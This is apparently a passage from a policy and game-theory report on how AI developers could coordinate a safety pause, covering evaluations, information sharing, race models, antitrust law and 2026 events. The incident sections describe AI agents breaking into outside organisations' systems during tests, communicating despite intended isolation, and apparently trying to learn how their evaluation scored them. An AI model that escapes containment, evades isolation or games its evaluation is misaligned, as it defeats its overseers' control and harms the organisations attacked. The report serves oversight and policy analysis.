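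### The 2025 cross-company tests

Developers have tried parts of this on a smaller scale. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and each published a report on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's parallel report (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

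All six models were already on the market, so neither company tested the other's unreleased models, such as GPT-5, which came out that August. The testers used the same interfaces as outside programmers, and both companies relaxed some safety filters to let the tests run. OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning and quoted from it, while Bowman and colleagues could not use tests that depend on a model's private reasoning.

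Bowman and colleagues found no model severely misaligned. They judged o3 at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with plainly harmful requests, such as planning attacks. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed their instructions well but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of how often models make up facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions.

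The two companies exchanged results before publication, partly to avoid major misunderstandings. Each knew what the other had found and could discuss what it meant, and publication then let everyone see the findings. This is close to a public event. But the companies had not agreed that any result would lead to a pause, and they reached no shared verdict because each had used its own tests. Both warned against precise comparisons between the models. A developer also could not learn much from such tests about what its rival was training at the time, which it would need to know during a pause.

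### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. Alaga and Schuett recommended that it require members to commit to pausing. In March 2025 its members signed a narrower agreement. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information they may share: weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to steal them, and "capabilities of concern", which could cause large-scale harm. The last category includes help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and models acting autonomously, so it covers the kind of finding that might justify a pause.

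Only members of the Frontier Model Forum receive the information. The Forum's *AI Security Landscape* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which leaves out xAI and every Chinese developer. In February 2026, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and safety protocols, and announced plans for a trial with developers outside the Forum. In May, a brief from the Forum (2026) described how a developer might also tell a government about a new capability, informally and by mutual agreement.

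The exchanges are confidential, so the public cannot see which dangers members have reported or whether any member changed its plans as a result. Sharing is voluntary, and the announcement of the agreement mentions no duty to pause. A member that learned of a danger this way would know that at least one other company had found it, but would have no promise about what that company would do.

Voluntary sharing also affects what a developer can infer from silence. In the running example, a developer with a positive result is 96 percent confident that the other has one too. If it withholds its result and hears nothing from the other, its confidence falls to about 92 percent when developers share half of their positive results, and to 71 percent when they share 90 percent, because silence then more often means that the other's tests missed the danger. Reporting its own finding would remove most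 of the doubt, so an agreement that members usually honour gives each of them more reason to report.

### A conditional promise to pause

Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, which Scientific American dates to 4 June 2026, is mainly about the possibility that AI systems will soon design their own successors. Near the end, the company writes that it would expect to "slow down or temporarily pause" if its leading rivals verifiably did the same. Felstead drew attention to this statement that month.

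The sentence opens with a further condition, which Felstead also reports, that systems for verifying a pause would have to exist first. These systems would have to show that developers around the world had stopped and that nobody was secretly using the slowdown to get ahead. Anthropic promised research towards such systems. It also wrote that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and that someone would have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates. Alaga and Schuett had proposed that a failed test would trigger the pause, meeting a safety threshold would end it and an auditor would adjudicate.

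The statement is an expectation, not a binding commitment. Even binding promises of this form might achieve nothing, because if two developers each promise to pause once they can verify that the other has paused, both can keep their promises by never pausing. They would also need a common starting date, or one would have to pause first and accept the loss if the other did not follow.

A company can still help by publishing a promise, which shows rivals that it sees itself in an assurance problem. How far they should believe it depends on the payoffs. Morris and Shin found that parties can trust each other's announcements if neither would gain from the other acting while it stayed out. Anthropic acknowledges that this does not hold for a pause, since a developer that secretly continued "could inherit the lead". It therefore insists on verification, which it expects to be harder than it was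 for nuclear arms because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos.

### Racing when the danger is common knowledge

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* studies the incentives that remain when developers have no doubt about the danger. Two developers choose how fast to advance their models, from 0 (a full stop) to 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable model is ahead of safety research, there is some risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. In the basic version, both developers can always see how capable the models are and how far safety research has advanced.

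A developer's profit grows at a rate *α* as its own capability advances and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* as its rival's does. The developers can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research. The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as costly as the actual risk does:

| Effective hazard | What the developers can do in equilibrium |
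|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Race, but not keep pace with safety research permanently |
| Between the two limits | Either race or pace |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pace, but not race in all circumstances |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth the developers get if both race rather than pace. The upper limit is the growth a developer gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 1/2, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

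Suppose that developers discount future profits at a rate of 3 and start level with each other and with safety research. At a constant hazard of 0.9, joint pacing is worth 0.40 to each developer and joint racing 0.345, as multiples of the current rate of profit. Each prefers joint pacing, but joint racing is also an equilibrium. This is an assurance problem, and the developers cannot infer from common knowledge of the danger which outcome to expect.

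If the hazard is only 0.4, racing is worth about 0.417 to each developer, which is more than pacing is worth. The developers would then race even if they trusted each other completely. Both companies get the outcome they prefer, so there is no social dilemma between them. Their interests conflict with everyone else's, because the only loss from a disaster included in the model is the companies' lost profits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that pacing would be easier to sustain if developers also took account of the harm to society.

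Delay makes a pause harder too. If the models are already ahead of safety research, they remain dangerous during a pause until the research catches up. At a constant hazard of 0.9, two developers that are level with each other will wait in the pacing equilibrium, rather than keep racing, only if the research catches up in less than about 0.12 units of time, roughly a ninth of the average time before a disaster.

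Secrecy can create a true social dilemma. In a further version of the model, developers see each other's progress only when an AI system is deployed, after a fixed delay. A developer that breaks a pacing arrangement can therefore build a lead before its rival responds. With the same numbers as before, when the hazard is 0.9, pacing is an equilibrium only if the delay is at most about 0.61 units of time. When the hazard is 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.09. With longer delays, both developers would still gain from pacing together, but each would gain more by racing in secret. Once the hazard reaches 1, pacing can be an equilibrium for any delay, although racing remains one too.

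Verification can therefore turn a social dilemma into an assurance problem by exposing a breach sooner, as well as reassuring developers about each other's intentions. The analysis may understate the value of verification because it assumes that a hidden AI model does no harm until its developer deploys it. Alaga and Schuett point out that people can steal or leak such a model, and that the developer's own use of it can be risky.

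### Race experiments with people and language models

Two experiments in 2026 tested how players behave in a simplified AI race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) describes one of them, in which 338 people played in pairs. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

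*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) uses the same game to study language models and lists all its payoffs. In each round, two safe players earn 1 each, and two unsafe players earn 2 each. If they differ, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. A player therefore earns 1.4 more in that round by developing unsafely, whatever the rival does.

The player who is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, and tied players share it. But a winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which it was unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The average race lasts nine rounds, which gives a player these expected totals:

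| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against always safe | Always safe against always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

If players had to choose one policy for the whole race, the two higher risks would create an assurance problem, in which being safe is the best reply to a safe rival, even though unsafe development yields a higher payoff in every round. At a maximum risk of 60 percent, a player would need to be about 68 percent confident that the rival would be safe before choosing to be safe too. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, 3 percent confidence would be enough.

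When players can switch between safe and unsafe play, they again have an incentive to be unsafe. Against a rival that is always safe, a player who is unsafe in only one of nine rounds wins the whole prize and can expect a total of about 99, even at the highest risk. Restraint can last only if players expect their rivals to respond to unsafe play.

Players often chose unsafe development at all three risk levels. Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups, which was their main planned comparison. Players' attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

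The rival's previous move mattered more. In the most detailed analyses, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were almost twice as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. Players who were behind tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, though this effect was statistically significant in only some analyses. An unsafe first move also predicted more unsafe moves later. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing.

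If companies react to each other in the same way, visible restraint by one could encourage restraint in the others, and one visible breach could lead to more. However, a setback in the game harms only the player who took the risk, while an AI disaster could harm every developer. The experiment also varied only the level of risk, so it did not test whether a public warning or an agreement would have changed what people did.

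Pham and colleagues had language models play the game in groups of two to five. The game is harsher for larger groups. In a group of five, each player loses 0.2 per round if all play safe and earns 0.8 if all play unsafe. The seven model versions tested had no common strategy, and adding players did not steadily raise or lower the amount of unsafe play. Models that played unsafe equally often sometimes reacted quite differently to their rivals or to falling behind.

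Some models could state the rules but lost track of the race or miscalculated their expected payoffs, and describing the same game differently could change their choices. These results are therefore poor evidence of how companies would behave, but they suggest caution if developers ever use language models to predict a rival's response to a pause.

### Assurance problem or social dilemma?

Observers disagree about which problem real developers face. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) questions the common view that a mutual pause is extremely hard to arrange. She points out that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say that AI poses a grave danger, and asks whether a pause would really fail to happen if they talked and decided they wanted one. She expects that they could work out the details of verification and win over the other people they needed, including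 China's leader. She in effect treats the situation as an assurance problem, though she does not use that term. On her account, the people involved want the same outcome but have not yet seriously tried to reach it.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* takes the opposite view in its title. It says everyone might be safer if all slowed down, but any company or country that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits an assurance problem equally well. Which problem developers face depends on what each would do if it were certain the others had stopped. Anthropic has said it would expect to stop as well. If the others would use the opportunity to take the lead, Axios is right about them, and the kind of talks Grace has in mind would not be enough without penalties or inspections.

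The kind of problem the parties face can also change as their view of the danger changes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. If the states fear losing to each other more than they fear losing control of AI, both race. As the harm they expect from losing control rises, they can reach a point where each would pause if it trusted the other to do so. If they expect still greater harm, each would pause whatever the other did. When the winner gains a smaller advantage, a stable joint pause becomes possible at a lower level of expected harm. The model assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. It concerns governments, but companies could face similar trade-offs.

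It also allows for a leader that pauses while the state behind it races to overtake. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the developer that is behind races too, but in the pacing equilibrium it slows down once it has caught up, so the leader can wait. Alaga and Schuett propose that both developers stop work on similar models at the same time. This would keep the second developer from building the same dangerous model, but it would also keep that developer in second place, where people in the race experiment tended to take more risks.

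## Since July 2026: incidents, disclosures and talks between developers

Developers can respond together to a danger only if each is confident enough that the others have seen it and will act. In 2026 much of the evidence of such dangers came from the developers' own models. During tests, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission. Each case suggested that a company's methods for containing its most capable models could fail. Rivals learned of these cases at different times and then had to judge what the others would do.

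### When each incident became public

| Developer | When its models entered outside systems | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April, at three organisations | 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed the cases |
| Google | From May | About 19 September |
| OpenAI | 11 to 13 July, at Hugging Face | 16 July, when Hugging Face announced an attack |

Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's cases in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. The dates for the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

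The attack on Hugging Face was the last of the incidents to happen but the first to become public. The law firm Holland & Knight describes it as the first confirmed case of a leading AI company losing control of its own model during testing. Anthropic's and Google's models had entered outside systems earlier, but this was not yet public. Anthropic's earliest case took between three and four months to become public, and Google's took about four.

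A company may have noticed an incident late, so these gaps do not show how long it kept a finding to itself. OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack. Until then, Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI had the means to find out who. In Halpern and Moses's terms, the two companies together had distributed knowledge of what had happened, though neither knew it alone.

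A developer that found such a case in June and had heard of none elsewhere two months later could conclude little from that, because disclosure can take four months. But it also had no firm basis for expecting that rivals had found the same danger. The 96 percent confidence in the running example comes from knowing that the other developer has run two tests of known accuracy. The companies had no such figure for how often a rival's models would get out during testing, or for how often the rival would notice.

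ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said by 15 September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta disclosed no incident along with the decision. Rivals could infer that Meta had found something serious enough to justify waiting, but they would have needed the evidence behind the decision to judge whether the same problem affected their own models.

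More cases followed, including the hacking of an Australian government website. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court may not accept that count, but if it is roughly right, OpenAI's rivals had been judging the danger from a small part of what OpenAI knew.

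### What the August reports added

On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on the July attack, as Fortune described in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research studies how to keep such models under control.

METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to Holland & Knight, roughly 95 percent of the agents ran an internal research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, and less to steal the answers. Other developers also train models to score well, so they had some reason to think their models might behave the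 same way.

Two outside organisations had examined the incident, so rivals did not have to rely on OpenAI's account of it. The basic facts were now close to common knowledge among developers, but how to respond to them was not. OpenAI alone paused some of its training and slowed other work after the attack, and no existing agreement specified whether its competitors should also pause after an incident of this kind.

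### The July letter and the replies to Amodei

In July, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

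Every company learned from the letter that senior people at its rivals were worried. The letter did not settle whether the companies faced an assurance problem or a social dilemma, because in either case a company would feel pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories also could not commit their employers to anything.

On 12 September Dario Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Holland & Knight summarise its proposal in three steps:

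1. Developers give independent evaluators continuing access to their internal systems, much like that of employees.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits. A model that showed a certain capability, for example, would have to pass certain safety checks before its developer continued.
3. Governments extend the arrangement to non-democratic countries, with inspections to verify it.

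Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the same day that they agreed with Amodei. Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to have evaluators with "employee-like access", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026).

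The essay and the replies were public, so each of the four companies could be almost certain that the others had seen them, and it became common belief that four leaders had endorsed slower development. It is less clear that the danger itself became common belief, because the leaders gave no shared estimate of its size. In an interview quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, Amodei said that the probability of something bad happening was "very low" if companies built AI in the right way and "very high" if they did not. Two people could accept both statements and still disagree completely about whether current practice was good enough. The evidence was also uneven, because Google's incidents became public only a week after Hassabis replied.

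The replies gave even less detail about what each company would do. None of the published promises included a starting date, a speed limit or a test result that would trigger a slowdown. Like generals who agree that they should attack but have not chosen a day, the leaders could each sincerely favour a joint slowdown and still wait for someone else to begin.

Even a clear promise from each leader would have had to be quite reliable. Suppose that a joint pause needs all four companies, and that each will join only if it sees at least a 60 percent chance that the other three will pause. If each company thinks the others will keep their word independently and with equal probability, that probability has to be at least the cube root of 0.6, or about 84 percent. At 80 percent, the chance that all three others would pause is only about 51 percent, so no company would join.

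### How an evaluator can make evidence credible

A developer that reports a danger may be trying to get a rival to pause while it keeps working. It could prove its sincerity by publishing all its evidence, but Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Under the company's approach, evaluators see this information inside the company and then publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

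The running example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the first developer runs two tests and the second runs none. The first gets a positive result with a probability of 0.48. The second suspects that if the first found nothing, it would still claim to have found a danger 80 percent of the time. When it hears such a claim, it gives the claim this probability of being honest:

0.48 / (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.8) ≈ 0.54

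At a cost of 0.6, the second developer ignores the claim. An honest first developer can foresee this, so it continues too.

Now suppose that an evaluator inside the first company checks each claim. It endorses every honest claim but mistakenly endorses 5 percent of the dishonest ones. The probability that an endorsed claim is honest is

0.48 / (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.96

This is high enough for a joint pause. If the evaluator publishes its endorsement, the first developer also knows that the second has good reason to believe it.

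An evaluator that works with several developers may learn that they have all found the same thing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise of this kind, in which the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote a public report after the companies had approved what non-public information it could disclose.

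Suppose both developers in the running example have positive results and one evaluator has seen them. If the evaluator sends each developer a private report on that developer's own tests, each remains 96 percent confident that the other has found the danger. If the evaluator instead publishes a sentence stating that both have found the danger, each becomes certain that the other has, and neither has to reveal how its tests work. But if either developer can block the sentence, a developer that hopes to gain from the other's uncertainty may block it.

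### The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI offered

Before the first agreements, the companies and evaluators disputed who would control publication. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites an earlier Reuters finding that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, and on 15 October it announced that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams.

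On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers, Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how models behave, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside them. The main terms at the two companies were as follows:

| Developer and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | What it may publish |
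|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, without Anthropic's approval but subject to narrow redactions |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | The part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, after redactions |
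| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly resist control, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports, after redactions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | A report on released models only, after redactions |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

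A company can undermine an evaluation by removing the alarming parts of the evaluator's report. Several of the agreements reduce this risk by letting the evaluator state publicly what it could not examine or publish. METR can dispute Anthropic's redactions without revealing the hidden text. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the pilot. If evaluators use this right, a rival can at least tell a clean report from one with important gaps.

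Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff may study at least one internal-only model but may not publish results about such models, which are the results rivals would want most. Most of the agents in the July attack ran an internal research model, so an assessor under these terms could not have published what it learned about that model. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can put pressure on OpenAI but does not inform other developers.

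The commentator thezvi objects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Other developers would need that kind of check for a joint pause. An assessor who can examine only one training run cannot assure a rival that no other run is under way. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to such a check because METR can publish findings about the company's practices, but it too was written to assess risk, not to verify a pause.

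Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent enough. The companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although the two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against evaluators having other significant business ties to the companies they evaluate. Transluce, by contrast, accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace, but OpenAI still has to approve the staff Transluce sends.

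### Was OpenAI's promise kept?

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but the November terms fell short of that. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the AI safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Those conversations are largely limited to employees OpenAI approved in advance.

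OpenAI had also fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the July attack. He said that Altman had promised too much and that the company wanted to withdraw the promise quietly. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the firings was that the three had improperly shared information while working with outsiders on safety. Whether or not the firings were justified, they could make the remaining staff more careful about what they tell an assessor.

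OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce plans a second assessment with broader access in early 2027. The November agreements may therefore be a first step towards what Altman promised.

Rivals have to allow for both readings. Suppose that a competitor was 85 percent sure in September that OpenAI was the kind of company that keeps such promises. It thinks that a company of that kind would still offer limited terms at first 30 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for a less reliable one. After seeing the November terms, its confidence falls to

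(0.85 × 0.3) / (0.85 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.9) ≈ 0.65

If the competitor also needs two other companies to take part and is still 85 percent confident in each, the chance that all three take part is about 47 percent, down from 61. A pause that is worth joining only if that chance exceeds 60 percent was just possible in September but no longer is. The figures are illustrative, but they show how falling short on a fairly easy promise can weaken a more demanding one.

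### The talks between developers

Three days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind about safety for several weeks and that they needed no antitrust waiver to do so, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Business Today relays a report that the companies were also working on an industry standards body. Altman had reportedly told staff that they would have to create it without relying on the US government to lead.

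Standards could give the companies a shared view of which results are serious, which they lacked. But the talks seemed to be about cooperation on safety, not a broader agreement to slow or halt development, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* notes. Lehane also did not name SpaceXAI or Meta among the participants. If a slowdown needed every developer to take part, either company could undo one by the other three.

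By early October the companies' aims had apparently widened. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust liability that would let them coordinate a slowdown. This may be consistent with Lehane, since companies may need an exemption to agree on how fast to develop their models but not to discuss safety.

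### Sharing threat information and agreeing on pace

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds outright, such as agreements to limit output, however good the reasons for them. Holland & Knight warn that a court could put an agreement to slow AI development in this category. A court would probably view an agreement to fund safety research together quite differently if each company still set its own timetable.

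Threat information is easier to share. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests this statement as a model for AI companies, but says it does not settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

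A single message can both describe a threat and propose an agreement on pace. For example, a developer might tell a rival that its new model can escape from a test environment, and add that it will delay release by three months if the rival does the same. The warning can make the danger common belief, and the offer would help do the same for the response, but the legal risk comes from the offer.

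Some joint pauses need only the first part, and some, as in the running example, need no message at all. Felstead thinks purely voluntary pausing, where each company decides for itself, carries little antitrust risk because it involves no agreement. But without an agreement, developers need another reason to expect each other to pause, such as policies each company has published independently.

Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties, are also evidence of an agreement between competitors. He thinks separate contracts with a shared auditor, as in the coordinated pausing scheme, are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still reduce the others' output.

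Companies also have to consider the expense of a lawsuit they might win. Felstead points to years of litigation, damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses, and claims by states that federal officials cannot prevent. In the running example, the action threshold rises if each developer expects a legal cost after a successful agreed pause, just as it rises if a developer gains an advantage by continuing while the other pauses. An expected legal cost of 0.2 would raise the threshold from 60 to 75 percent.

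An agreement can still be worth this cost if it makes the developers trust each other more. Suppose it raises each developer's confidence from 70 to 90 percent. Pausing is worth 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.10 without the agreement. With it, pausing is worth 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.12 if the legal cost is 0.2, but only 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.03 if the legal cost is 0.3. A fairly small change in legal risk can therefore determine whether developers prefer to agree formally or to rely on each other informally.

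### The lawsuit and the dispute over an exemption

On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They argue that the companies agreed, mostly on 12 September, to slow development, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They cite Amodei's essay, the replies to it and the July letter as evidence.

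The plaintiffs object to competitors who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted by CBS News. The Supreme Court took a similar view in 1978, when it rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. The plaintiffs do not object to companies that slow down individually for safety. They also accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption, according to ETV Bharat.

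The plaintiffs have to show an agreement, which is difficult because the leaders publicly endorsed a goal but set no limit on anyone's output in their replies. Altman's one specific promise was about evaluators, and a company can admit them without coordinating with anyone. Still, the suit gives companies a reason to be vague, because the more precisely they state in public what they will do if others do the same, the more their statements help both other companies and plaintiffs.

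Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate discussions between companies, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for some safety discussions. Officials were mostly unreceptive. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use it to keep out challengers. His predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing laws already covered dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety, so companies need no exemption.

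Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, took a similar position and offered to meet any AI company with a concrete concern. Companies can also ask the department to review a specific plan in advance. These assurances help companies that want to share threat information, but they do not show that an agreement on the pace of development would be lawful. Kanter and Woodward were talking about collaboration on safety and security, and a court could treat a slowdown as a limit on output even if its purpose was sincere.

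Other critics worry that companies would abuse an antitrust exemption. aicentral argues in *The “Safety” Cartel* that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether a rival's model passes it. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and some smaller technology companies also fear an arrangement that strengthens the largest developers. A smaller developer has less reason to join a pause if the leading developers decide which models count as dangerous, because it cannot easily tell a real warning from an attempt to hold it back. An auditor that published its criteria before testing any models would make it harder for companies to skew a threshold against a rival or hold one back with a false warning.

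In December 2024, the federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They opened a public inquiry into a replacement in February 2026 and closed it to comments in May, but had issued no new guidance by July, according to aicentral.

### The Banks and Schiff proposal

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrower exemption. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, about cyber and biological threats, and about attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. As described, it would leave agreements on the pace of development under existing law. It could have encouraged companies to tell each other sooner about incidents like those of April and May, but an agreement to pause because of them would have remained as legally risky as before.

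The proposal's progress depended on a much larger bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in 2026. A Senate vote to begin debate on the bill failed by 50 to 46 in July, and the Senate was still at an impasse in early November (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). On 1 December lawmakers were still arguing over the final bill's contents, including new limits on chip exports to China.

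The House version of the same defence bill would also renew an older law that gives companies legal protection when they share cyber threat information with the government. Congress had extended that law only until 11 December 2026, and the House version would extend it to 2035.

Legislation could also remove the need for an agreement. Felstead notes that if a statute required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, complying with it would not be a conspiracy. Congress had passed no such law by December. A more modest law on incident reporting could still shorten delays like those of 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to expand the reporting of safety incidents and to require audits when AI systems help build their successors. If developers had to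 report incidents promptly and regulators published the reports, a developer could treat a rival's silence as evidence that nothing had happened, and would no longer have to wait for the rival to volunteer what it knew.
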